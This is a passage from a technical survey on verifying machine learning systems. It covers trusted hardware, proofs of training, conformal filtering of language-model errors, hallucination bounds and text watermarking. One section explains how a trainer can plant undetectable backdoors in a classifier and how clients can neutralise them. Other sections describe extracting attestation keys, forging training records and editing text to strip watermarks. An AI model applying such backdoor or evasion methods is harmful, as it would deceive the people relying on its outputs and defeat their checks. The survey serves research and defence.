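Some processors have a protected area that runs a program out of the owner's reach and signs a statement of which program ran. *ZK-SR117* (2026), which proposes cryptographic audits of bank lending, calls this the dominant approach in industry today. It takes much less computation than a proof. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites running times 1.05 to 2.13 times the normal ones for older image classifiers. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the protection slowed typical language model queries on H100 processors by less than 7%, with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

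The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. *VeriLLM* (2025) warns of side channels, such as timing differences that reveal secrets. Physical access is a particular problem because the provider the user distrusts often has the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract the keys that sign such statements.

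Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses records of training instead. The developer saves the weights at intervals, along with the data used in between. A verifier reruns the training between some of these saved points and checks that it reaches nearly the same weights. It can't require an exact match because different processors round differently, and a forger can exploit this tolerance. Szyller notes that people can fake such records with the techniques used to make adversarial examples. In 2024, Megha Srivastava and colleagues controlled the rounding closely enough to repeat training exactly on different processors, for models of up to 117 million parameters. The verifier still needs the training data and enough computing power to rerun the training.

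| Evidence | What it shows | Trusted base | Cost | Largest model reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference (FlashProve) | The committed integer model gives the checked output | Cryptographic assumptions, verifier program | 72–94 times normal GPU time | 400 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | Each step used the committed data and weights | Cryptographic assumptions, verifier program | About 1,000 times the step itself | 13 billion |
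| Trusted hardware | A stated program ran unaltered | Manufacturer, chip, physical security | Under 7% for typical queries | 70 billion (2024) |
| Training records | Repeated stretches give the recorded weights | Forging a record is harder than training | Storage, plus rerunning some or all of the training | 117 million (exact repeats, 2024) |

A proof of computation shows that a particular model produced an answer, but not that the answer is correct. If the triage classifier labels a heart attack "not urgent", a valid proof confirms that the committed classifier gave that label. A proof of training has the same limit because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, a developer can run the promised procedure on skewed data, or run it flawlessly on good data and still get a poor model. Proving that an individual answer is right requires a separate definition of correctness and a proof that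 the answer meets it.

### Tampering that no efficient test can detect

A developer can also tamper with a model in a way that no outside test will find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier that approves loans. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it find a tiny change to any application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that gets the loan approved. It could then sell these changes to applicants.

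The theorem comes in two versions. In the first, the tester can send the classifier any inputs but can't see its weights. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can turn any classifier into a tampered one, and no efficient algorithm without the trainer's secret key can find an input on which the two differ. The tampered classifier therefore passes every accuracy test that the original passes. In the second version, the tester sees all the weights and the training data, and still can't tell the tampered classifier from an honest one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove the second version only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and under more specific assumptions about which problems are hard.

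The theorem limits robustness certification. In a tampered classifier, every input has a nearby one that gets a different label, so a verifier that never certifies falsely cannot certify it. If such a verifier were efficient and regularly certified honest classifiers from the same training method, it could distinguish them from tampered ones, which the theorem rules out. For these training methods, it must therefore almost always fail to certify honest classifiers too. The exact verifiers and bound propagation tools described earlier don't contradict this, because they can run out of time or return bounds too loose to certify anything.

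A proof of training doesn't solve the problem by itself either. In the second version, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so it could still prove that the algorithm ran correctly. The bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or get proof that the company drew them fairly. This works if the company only provides computing power, but not if the bank also relies on the company to choose the training method.

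### Removing the effect without detecting it

A client can also try to make tampering harmless without finding out whether it happened. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that backdoors of the first kind can survive further training on clean data. They also analyse adding random noise to each input before classifying it, which works if the client knows how large the attacker's changes to the input can be. However, a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

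Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan gave a stronger answer in 2024. It uses random self-reducibility, which means computing the answer for one input from the answers for several random ones. Suppose the correct label f(x) is 0 if a fixed but unknown subset of the bits in x contains an even number of ones, and 1 if it contains an odd number. To label x, the client draws a random input r and forms a second input by flipping the bits of x wherever r has a one. The client has the model label r and the second input, then answers 0 if the labels agree and 1 if they differ. If both labels are correct, this answer is always f(x).

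Each of the two inputs is completely random on its own, so the attacker's choice of x has no effect on what the model receives. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each attempt fails at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over five attempts fails less than once in 10,000. The client gets this guarantee without needing to know whether the model has a backdoor.

Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan prove versions of this for labels that are close to a linear function or a polynomial. For another class of functions, they can use the suspect model to build a clean replacement. The client doesn't need to trust or see the model's internals, but the correct labels must have the assumed mathematical structure, which nobody has shown for medical diagnoses or a language model's replies.

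## Errors of text generators, from 2023

A prediction set is practical for a diagnosis because a hospital can list every diagnosis and score each one, but nobody can list and score every possible letter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. Many of them would be acceptable, since the same facts can be worded in many ways, but a missing "not" can make an acceptable letter dangerous. One letter can also contain 38 true statements and two false ones, and a single verdict on the whole letter would not tell a doctor which ones are false.

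Since 2023, researchers have adapted conformal prediction to text, mainly by offering several complete answers or by deleting doubtful claims from a single answer. Theorists have also proved that certain language models must make false statements at some minimum rate.

### Sampling until an answer is acceptable

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, drew answers from a model one at a time instead of scoring every possible answer. Their procedure has three thresholds:

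1. Draw an answer, and discard it if its estimated quality is below the first threshold.
2. Discard it too if its similarity to an answer already in the set exceeds the second threshold. Otherwise add it.
3. Stop when the estimated confidence that the set contains an acceptable answer reaches the third threshold, or after 20 draws.

If each draw had an independent 30% chance of being acceptable, seven draws would be enough for 90% coverage. In practice the draws are related and the chance is unknown, so Quach and colleagues choose the thresholds with Learn then Test. This gives a guarantee with a stated confidence, for instance 95% confidence that at least 90% of new prompts get a set with an acceptable answer. If no combination of thresholds passes the test, the method abstains.

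Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target. But the guarantee applies to the set of outputs as a whole, so a doctor who receives five X-ray reports still has to work out which one is right. They therefore add another threshold to select individual sentences, and guarantee that all the selected sentences are correct with a stated probability.

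Whether an output is "acceptable" also depends on an automatic check. A summary passed if its word-overlap score with a human-written summary was at least 0.35, and a summary with one wrong figure could easily reach that score.

If none of the sampled answers to a question is acceptable, no threshold can help. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lowest error rate such methods can guarantee is therefore roughly the share of calibration questions with no acceptable sampled answer. If that share is 12%, the hospital can't promise more than about 88% coverage. Leaving those questions out of the calibration set would make the guarantee look better, but the set would no longer resemble the questions users ask.

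### Deleting doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method that returns one answer, after making it less specific until it is likely enough to be correct. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a risk score. The method deletes the claims whose scores reach a threshold and joins the rest back together.

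Suppose the hospital's generator drafts this letter, and a doctor checks each claim:

| Claim | Risk score | Correct? | With threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient had her appendix removed on 3 May | 0.05 | Yes | Kept |
| She went home two days later | 0.10 | Yes | Kept |
| She can take paracetamol for the pain | 0.20 | Yes | Kept |
| She has no drug allergies | 0.45 | No | Deleted |
| She has a check-up in six weeks | 0.60 | Yes | Deleted |

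The lowest score of any false claim is 0.45, so filtering removes every false claim from this letter at any threshold up to 0.45. This number is the letter's limit. A letter without false claims has an infinite limit. The hospital computes the limits of 99 past letters whose claims doctors have checked, and uses the tenth lowest, here 0.30, as the threshold. A false claim remains in a new letter only if that letter's limit is among the ten lowest of all 100. At least 90% of filtered letters therefore contain no false claim, by the same rank argument as for the triage classifier.

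As with prediction sets, the choice of score affects only how useful the result is, in this case how many claims are kept. For the best score they tested, Mohri and Hashimoto asked GPT-4 the same question five more times and counted how many of the new answers contained the claim. On biographies, deleting about half of the claims raised the share of GPT-4's answers without false claims from about 25% to about 80%. On search questions, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised this share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth produced a similar gain.

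Averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data, the achieved levels closely matched the targets. However, each dataset had only 50 answers, 25 of them used for calibration, and the achieved level varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine points.

### Different subjects and dependent steps

Using the same threshold for every prompt can concentrate errors in some subjects. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, measured this on texts in eight categories, with a target of 80% of filtered texts free of errors. For Mistral 7B, a small open model, the share was 86% for texts about inventions and 73% for those about landmarks. For Gemma 3 12B, it ranged from 65% to 88% across the categories.

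They then trained a small network to predict a threshold from the prompt, divided each risk score by the predicted threshold, and calibrated on separate data. The overall guarantee holds no matter how bad the predictions are. With their predictions, every category averaged within 2.3 points of the target for both models, although results on individual splits typically varied by about six points.

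Both methods deleted about 82% of Mistral's correct claims, leaving fewer than four claims per text. Adapting the threshold mostly moved deletions from one category to another. Keeping more correct claims would require a risk score that better separates them from false ones.

When a filter deletes one step of a mathematical argument, it can remove the support for the next. In a proof that √2 is irrational, for example, "p² is even" doesn't follow if the filter has deleted "p² = 2q²". In 2025, Rubin-Toles and colleagues proposed a method that records which steps depend on which and keeps a step only if it also keeps everything the step depends on. Hittesdorf and colleagues found that at targets above 90% this method deletes up to 60% of correct claims.

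One reason is that its risk score, like the one for GPT-4, counts how often the model produces the same step again. In one solution with 12 correct steps, the model used Vieta's formulas, a valid technique it rarely chose in other attempts, so the filter deleted all 12. Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a score that combines this count with other features, such as a step's position and its links to other steps. This score kept nine of the 12 steps.

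On 202 competition problems with a 97% target, the trained score kept an average of 1.76 steps per solution, up from 0.73, and the achieved level was within half a point of the target. The solutions averaged 7.3 steps, so the filter deleted about three-quarters of the steps, even though 81% of the solutions contained no errors before filtering. At targets of 98% and 99%, it deleted every step because too few calibration solutions contained errors to estimate a threshold reliably.

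### Certified prefixes

The early steps of a wrong solution are often correct. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) keep every step up to the first one whose risk score exceeds a threshold. They calibrate the threshold so that the probability of an error in the kept steps, called a prefix, is at most a chosen level.

In one example, James has 90 cards, 40 of them water cards. He loses eight water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the task is to find the percentage of his cards that are now water cards. The model correctly computes the original 90 cards and the 32 remaining water cards, but then adds 14 to 90 without subtracting the eight lost cards. This third step gets a high risk score, so the method keeps only the first two. A second model continues from there and reaches the right answer, 33%.

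With a target risk of 5%, the method kept 97.2% of steps on arithmetic problems and 81.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. At similar measured risk, a filter that accepts or rejects whole solutions kept 95.8% and 77.9%. These shares are much higher than those for facts in biographies, partly because Cheung and colleagues could use a model trained to grade mathematical steps.

In five of eight comparisons, the prefix helped other models finish the problem more than the best of three alternatives did: the question alone, the full solution, or a solution that had passed the whole-solution filter. The guarantee doesn't cover what the second model writes. It is also marginal, and Cheung and colleagues found that risk tended to be higher for the longest solutions and for harder problems.

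### Empty answers, wrong labels and new prompts

All these deletion methods count an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claim. A filter can therefore meet any target by deleting everything, so a buyer can learn little from the target without knowing what share of the correct claims survives. On GSM8K, 6.4% of the prefixes were empty.

A filtered answer can be useless even if it keeps some content. Asked for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1, GPT-4 got the second term wrong and answered 3i instead of i. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter kept the two correct terms and removed the final answer. Deletion can also make a text more dangerous. If a filter keeps "take ibuprofen for the pain" in a patient's letter but deletes "stop if your stomach hurts", every remaining claim is true, but the patient misses a warning. A hospital could add a second requirement, for example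 that 95% of filtered letters keep every warning, and use Learn then Test to calibrate the filter to meet both requirements.

The guarantee also limits only the errors that annotators would label as errors. If annotators call some false claims correct, the filter learns to let similar claims through. Suppose the labelled error rate is at most 10%, and 5% of filtered letters contain a false claim that an annotator would have called correct. The true error rate can then be as high as 15%. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves after finding extensive errors in earlier work by paid crowd workers. Rubashevskii and colleagues labelled claims with GPT-4o and compared its labels with human judgement on 40 claims. Most disagreements were correct claims that GPT-4o had called false, which makes the filter stricter, but 40 claims are too few to rule out a substantial rate of false claims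 labelled correct.

The guarantee also stops holding under distribution shift, for instance when a new clinic starts using the letter generator or the vendor updates the model. Doctors then have to label new letters. Wang and colleagues simulated such a shift by calibrating on questions from one academic subject and testing on another. They compared an existing method with a score that also measures how much the question changes the predictions at each of the model's internal layers. With this score, the share of prediction sets with no correct answer fell from 14.4% to 11.9%, averaged over five models, and the sets became smaller. They don't claim that the score restores the guarantee.

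### Why certain models must make errors

Filters don't change the generator, so whether better training could make them unnecessary is a separate question. Researchers call a model's plausible false statements hallucinations. In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a lower bound on how often some models hallucinate, even when all their training data is true.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays. Suppose the training data contains 10,000 statements of such facts, counting repeats, and 2,000 of them appear exactly once. The chance that the next statement from the same source is new is then about 20%. This estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, assumes only that the statements are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. In a random ordering of the 10,000 statements, the last one differs from all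 the others exactly when it is one of the 2,000, which has a probability of 20%.

A model that matches its source must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements that are not in its training data. Nothing in the data separates the true ones from the false ones, and a birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so almost all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. In general, the hallucination rate is at least the share of statements that appear exactly once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and terms that are small when there is plenty of data and far more possible falsehoods than facts. A model is calibrated in this sense if statements it gives similar probabilities appear in the source with that probability on average.

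In 2025, Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Vempala and Edwin Zhang derived a more general bound by comparing generation with classification. Let V be the set of plausible texts that are valid and E the set of plausible texts that contain errors. Imagine a test in which half the texts are valid ones from the training source and half are random members of E. Any language model can take this test if one treats a text as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If the resulting labels are wrong on a share c of the test, then

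share of generated texts with errors ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the total that the source gives them.

The proof splits 2c into the share of E above the cut-off and the share of source texts below it. The model generates each text above the cut-off with probability more than 1/|E|, so the first share is at most the model's probability of generating an error above the cut-off. The second share is at most δ plus the model's probability of generating a text below the cut-off. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest is the probability of errors below the cut-off. Adding the limits on the two shares gives the bound.

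For a birthday that the training data never mentions, no classifier can do better than guessing. If such birthdays make up 20% of the questions, c is at least about 10%, and the model must err on about 20% of questions when δ is small. The bound also applies when a pattern exists but the model is too simple to represent it. For instance, a model that uses only the previous two words can't determine whether a sentence should end in "out of her mind" or "out of his mind".

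### How abstaining avoids the bound

The bound is informative only when δ is small. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to keep it small. If the texts above the cut-off had too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities by one factor would improve the model's predictions, and training should produce such a simple improvement.

The models that must err are therefore pretrained ones that closely match their source, and they err on facts that can't be inferred from the rest of the data and often appear in it only once. The argument about facts seen once does not apply to facts that appear many times. Later training can make δ larger. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a test of general knowledge after pretraining, but much less so after the training that turned it into an assistant.

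A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever the data lacks a birthday. The source text almost never contains that reply, so the model gives it about 20 percentage points more probability than the source does. δ is then about 20%, and the bound falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system of this kind, which answers a fixed list of stored questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

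"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) attributes language models' continued guessing partly to how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported in 2025 that its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A test that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher.

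Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At t = 75%, the model loses three points per error, so guessing raises its expected score only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. This rewards abstention but doesn't guarantee an error rate. A conformal filter does guarantee one, by withholding individual claims. Neither method supplies a fact the model lacks, such as a person's birthday, which requires another source, such as a search tool.

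### Language generation in the limit

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan asked in 2024 whether enough examples alone can make a generator error-free. In their model, an adversary chooses a language, meaning an infinite set of valid texts, from a known and possibly infinite list. The adversary reveals the language's texts one at a time, in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. After each text, an algorithm must output one that the adversary hasn't yet revealed. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid.

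E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that for many lists no algorithm can work out which language the adversary chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can still generate valid texts for every list. After t examples, their algorithm looks at the first t candidates and discards any that lack a revealed text. It then finds the last remaining candidate that lies entirely inside every remaining candidate before it, and outputs a new text from that candidate. Eventually the true language meets this condition, because the algorithm has discarded every earlier candidate that doesn't contain it. Any later candidate that also meets the condition must lie inside the true language, so its texts are valid.

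The algorithm can end up using smaller and smaller parts of the language. Later in 2024, Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas proved that this loss is often unavoidable, as did Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju independently. An algorithm can eventually become able to produce every valid text and no invalid ones only for lists of candidate languages from which it could also identify the correct language.

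Suppose an adversary reveals only true statements from an infinite numbered list in which either all statements are true or exactly one is false. Before statement 7 is revealed, a model that can output it may produce the one falsehood, but excluding it may leave out a truth. The adversary can withhold statement 7 until the model excludes it, then reveal it and withhold another, so the model never settles on the right set.

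The loss can be small, though. In this example, a model that leaves out only the lowest-numbered statement it hasn't seen eventually makes no errors. Kleinberg and Fan Wei showed in 2025 that an algorithm can always stay valid and still produce a substantial part of the language. By their measure of density, the most an algorithm can guarantee for every list is half of the language.

### Whether all models must hallucinate

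*Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, makes the broadest claim. Given a list of models, its proof constructs a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer on the first input, from the first two models' answers on the second input, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on infinitely many inputs.

However, the proof first fixes the models and then defines the correct answers to contradict them, so it doesn't show that any model is wrong about facts such as birthdays or drug doses. It also requires a definite answer to every input, so "I don't know" counts as an error. Finally, the infinitely many inputs that a model gets wrong can be so rare that no user ever enters one.

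The results on generation in the limit don't give an error rate for real models. They assume that an adversary controls the order of the examples, and they set no limit on how long an algorithm takes to start producing only valid output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem shows that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors.

The conflict between avoiding errors and covering the whole language matters less for a letter generator, since a patient needs one valid letter, not every possible wording of it. But the generator still needs to cover the range of patients' conditions. If it wrote valid letters only about common conditions, it would avoid errors but leave patients with rare diseases without a letter.

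## Tracing generated content to its source, from 2023

A patient may want to know whether her doctor or a language model wrote a letter, even if it contains no errors. The proofs of computation described earlier can link a reply to a model, but only if the proof accompanies the text. A watermark is part of the text itself, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that readers don't notice but a detector with the right key can find.

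Watermarking can come with guarantees of four properties. Soundness means that the detector rarely flags text written without the key, which limits false accusations. Completeness means that it finds the mark in text the model generated. The third property is that watermarking doesn't change the text's quality, and the fourth, robustness, is that the mark survives editing. Each guarantee needs its own assumptions, and strengthening one often weakens another.

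### Green and red tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, mark text by making some tokens slightly more likely than the model would. Before each new token:

1. A keyed function of the previous token seeds a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
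3. The program adds δ to the score of every green token, converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token.

With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If "soon" and "shortly" are equally likely and only "soon" is green, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. But a red token that had a 99.9% probability still has at least 99.3%, so the scheme rarely blocks a word that has no good alternative.

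The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens G among all T tokens, and computes

z = (G − γT) / √( Tγ(1 − γ) )

Suppose a letter has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green at each token. A human author would use about 100 green tokens on average. If the detector finds 130, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. The probability of at least 130 green tokens by chance is about one in 75,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about three in 100,000.

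That rate assumes that the author wrote without any knowledge of the lists. A doctor who pastes two paragraphs from a generated letter into her own doesn't meet this condition. The rate also assumes that the colours behave like independent coin tosses, which isn't true when phrases repeat. If "pressure" is on the green list after "blood", every further mention of blood pressure adds another green token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair of adjacent tokens only once. Lists of a fixed size also make the colours slightly dependent, so the formula is an approximation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) instead colours each token independently, which allows an exact test.

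The probability is calculated over random choices of the lists, but the key fixes those lists for every letter. If a hospital's standard closing paragraph is mostly green under the current key, it will raise the score of every letter that contains it. Even at a rate of three in 100,000, a detector that checks a million human-written letters will flag about 30 of them.

To measure detection, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. The detector found 98.4% of them, including all 375 passages where the model had the most freedom in choosing words. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, such as ones the model had memorised.

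### Marks that leave the text unchanged

Favouring green tokens changes what the model writes. In 2022, Scott Aaronson proposed changing only the source of the randomness. Suppose a model gives "soon" a probability of 60% and "shortly" 40%. Ordinarily the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "soon" if the number is below 0.6. A watermarking program instead computes the number from the key and the preceding words. Averaged over possible keys, "soon" still has a 60% chance. A detector with the key can check whether the words match the numbers too closely to be a coincidence. But the same preceding words always give the same number, so someone who compares many replies may notice a pattern.

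Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) removed this weakness in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. Their program samples normally until the text contains enough randomness, then uses that text and the key to generate the random numbers for the rest. The same starting text almost never comes up twice, so the numbers look newly random each time. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the marked model from the original, even after testing it with many prompts selected by the algorithm. Any text written independently of the key has a negligible chance of triggering the detector.

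Completeness requires enough empirical entropy, which Christ and colleagues define as

−log₂ P(the model gives this response to this prompt)

A scheme that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged can't reliably mark a response that the model gives half the time. Suppose that, for any given text, at most one key in 100,000 causes a false alarm, and that the model writes "Take one tablet twice a day" half the time. Averaged over keys, the marked model also writes it half the time, but at most one key in 100,000 flags it, so the detector misses almost every copy. A response with a probability of one half has one bit of information, and one with b bits has a probability of 1/2^b. By the same reasoning, the detector can catch a response with b bits at most 2^b times in 100,000, so reliable detection needs about 17 bits. A long letter can easily contain that much, but a dose instruction or a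 line of code may not.

### Detection by anyone

If the key is secret, only the provider or someone it trusts can run the detector. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems with this. A patient may not want to send the provider a summary of her medical record for checking, and a court can't rely on a company to test text that the company is accused of generating. Publishing the key would let anyone run the detector, but it would also let anyone watermark their own text.

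Fairoze and colleagues use a digital signature, which the provider creates with a secret key and anyone can check with a public one. The model writes an opening passage, and the provider signs a hash of it. The provider then hides the signature in the text that follows, one bit per block of tokens, by regenerating each block until its hash gives the right bit. An error-correcting code makes the signature recoverable even if a limited number of blocks are too predictable to carry a bit.

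The scheme is unforgeable in the sense that, without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a text that passes the check unless it shares a sufficiently long run of tokens with genuine output. The robustness guarantee also requires a long enough run to remain intact. The text itself has to be long too. If the encoded signature had 500 bits and each block had ten tokens, the signature alone would take up 5,000 tokens, far more than most letters to patients.

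Unforgeability and robustness conflict, because if a mark survives small edits, someone can change "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a genuine letter and the letter will still appear to come from the provider. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines both properties relative to a chosen measure of closeness. The detector must flag texts that are close to genuine output, and a forger must be unable to make it flag any others. The provider therefore has to decide which edited versions it will accept responsibility for. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), theorists have shown that a mark can in principle be robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable, but such schemes will remain impractical until the hidden bits survive editing better.

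### Signed provenance records

A provider can also attach a signed record to a file. The main standard, C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), uses the file's metadata to store how the content was made or edited and who signed that information. Cameras can add such records too. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google's SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026) reports that Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone to do so through its own camera app.

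A valid record gives stronger evidence than a watermark. The signature works for text of any length, from a single sentence to a long report, and forging it requires stealing the key or breaking the cryptography. The trusted base still includes the signer, whose record may be false, and a genuine record from a camera doesn't show that the scene was real. A missing record proves nothing, since most files never had one and, as OpenAI notes, ordinary uploads, format changes and screenshots can remove it. If a patient copies the text of a letter into an email, the record is lost but a watermark in the wording remains. OpenAI therefore combines several signals.

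### Why no watermark resists every editor

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the content. They proved that no watermark is strong against an editor who has two things:

- a way to judge quality, meaning whether a text answers the prompt as well as the original does
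- a way to make small random edits that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and, in combination, can lead to a wide range of other good answers

The theorem covers every scheme, including those with a secret key, and the editor doesn't need to know which scheme the provider uses. It depends on the detector rarely flagging human authors. Such a detector must leave most good answers unflagged, so many unmarked alternatives exist.

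The edited text has to be as good as the original, but it doesn't have to say the same thing. A school essay can be replaced by any other that would earn the same grade. A hospital letter is more constrained because it must describe one patient's operation and drugs, and an editor who can't recognise a wrong dose doesn't satisfy the first assumption. Zhang and colleagues argue that both assumptions usually hold and will become easier to satisfy, since a model that can write good answers can probably also judge them. In their tests on three text watermarks, editing lowered average detection scores below the usual threshold, and GPT-4 judged the originals only slightly better than the edited texts.

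The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which resist a stated set of changes, much as a robustness certificate covers perturbations within a stated ball. A strict version of the green-list scheme that never uses red tokens has a simple guarantee of this kind. Replacing one token can change the colour of at most two tokens, the replaced one and the next. After any 200 replacements in a 1,000-token text, at least 600 tokens are still green, so z is still at least about 6.3.

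Other schemes offer such guarantees without changing the quality of the text. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) introduces a watermark that resists editing and leaves the distribution of texts unchanged. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a practical scheme with more varied output and faster detection than an earlier one, and a separate theoretical scheme that is proven to be undetectable. Zhang and colleagues consider weak watermarks useful for keeping generated text out of training data and for making cheating harder, though they won't stop a determined person.

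### Deployed watermarks and what they show

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, also changes only the source of randomness. The key and, usually, the previous four tokens determine pseudorandom scores for candidate tokens, and a knockout tournament based on those scores selects the next token. *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on auditing such systems, describes a trial on about 20 million live Gemini responses that found no statistically significant drop in user feedback. This suggests that quality was unchanged on average, although user ratings could miss a rare error in a medication dose.

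Anthropic began watermarking text with a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* included models as old as Claude Opus 3 in its list of marked models. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) says that a press release written by a person could carry the mark after Claude cleans it up or translates it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that translations can carry the mark because Claude chooses every word, but that light proofreading may change too few words to leave a detectable mark. A detected mark therefore shows that Claude was probably involved in producing a text, but not who wrote it.

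OpenAI announced its own system, textGrain, in October 2026. Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil* gives OpenAI's figures for a target false-positive rate of 1%. On subjects such as psychology, the detector found about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did much worse on mathematics. In another test on 400-token passages, changing a tenth of the words reduced detection from about 92% to 66%, and changing a quarter reduced it to 17%.

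A 1% false-positive rate is too high for accusing individuals. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 letters, each 200 tokens long, and ChatGPT wrote 50 of them. At an 80% detection rate, the detector flags 40 of those 50 and about ten of the other 950, so about one in five flagged letters is a false alarm.

*TextSeal* (2026) criticises one of SynthID-Text's detectors for estimating the probability that a text is marked without guaranteeing a false-positive rate. Conformal calibration could provide that guarantee for any detector. For example, if a detector is calibrated on 9,999 human-written letters and flags only letters that score higher than all of them, its average false-positive rate is at most one in 10,000, assuming new human-written letters are exchangeable with the calibration letters. *Watermarking* proposes a conformal method that sets separate limits on false attribution and on wrongly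 ruling out a provider.

Independent tests show that the reliability of watermark detection depends heavily on the text and the settings. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) generated code with and without SynthID-Text and found that 25–31% of the samples were identical, so no detector could tell them apart. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested a version from an open-source toolkit. That version had a 5.4% false-positive rate and returned "uncertain" for 80% of texts, and its watermarks rarely survived paraphrasing. Those results may not apply to the systems Google or Anthropic run.

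*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checker flagged only 36 of 200 images from OpenAI's own generator and none of the images from other sources. Most of the 200 probably predated the rollout of the marks.

Access to detectors is uneven. Google opened its SynthID Detector for images, video and audio to the public in October 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that a negative result doesn't prove that a person made the content. Users also have to send Google their files and trust its answer, and Fairoze and colleagues designed their scheme to avoid both requirements. Anthropic limits its text detector to eligible organisations, and Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that OpenAI will first give access to approved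 researchers.

Outsiders without access can't easily confirm that a provider watermarks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran a published test on Claude in which the model writes a number and then chooses one of four fruits. A watermark should shift the choice in a direction that depends on the number's digits. The test detected no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1 in any of ten initial set-ups, although Anthropic says the model's text is watermarked. Experiments on an open model showed that an ordinary design choice can hide an active watermark from this test.

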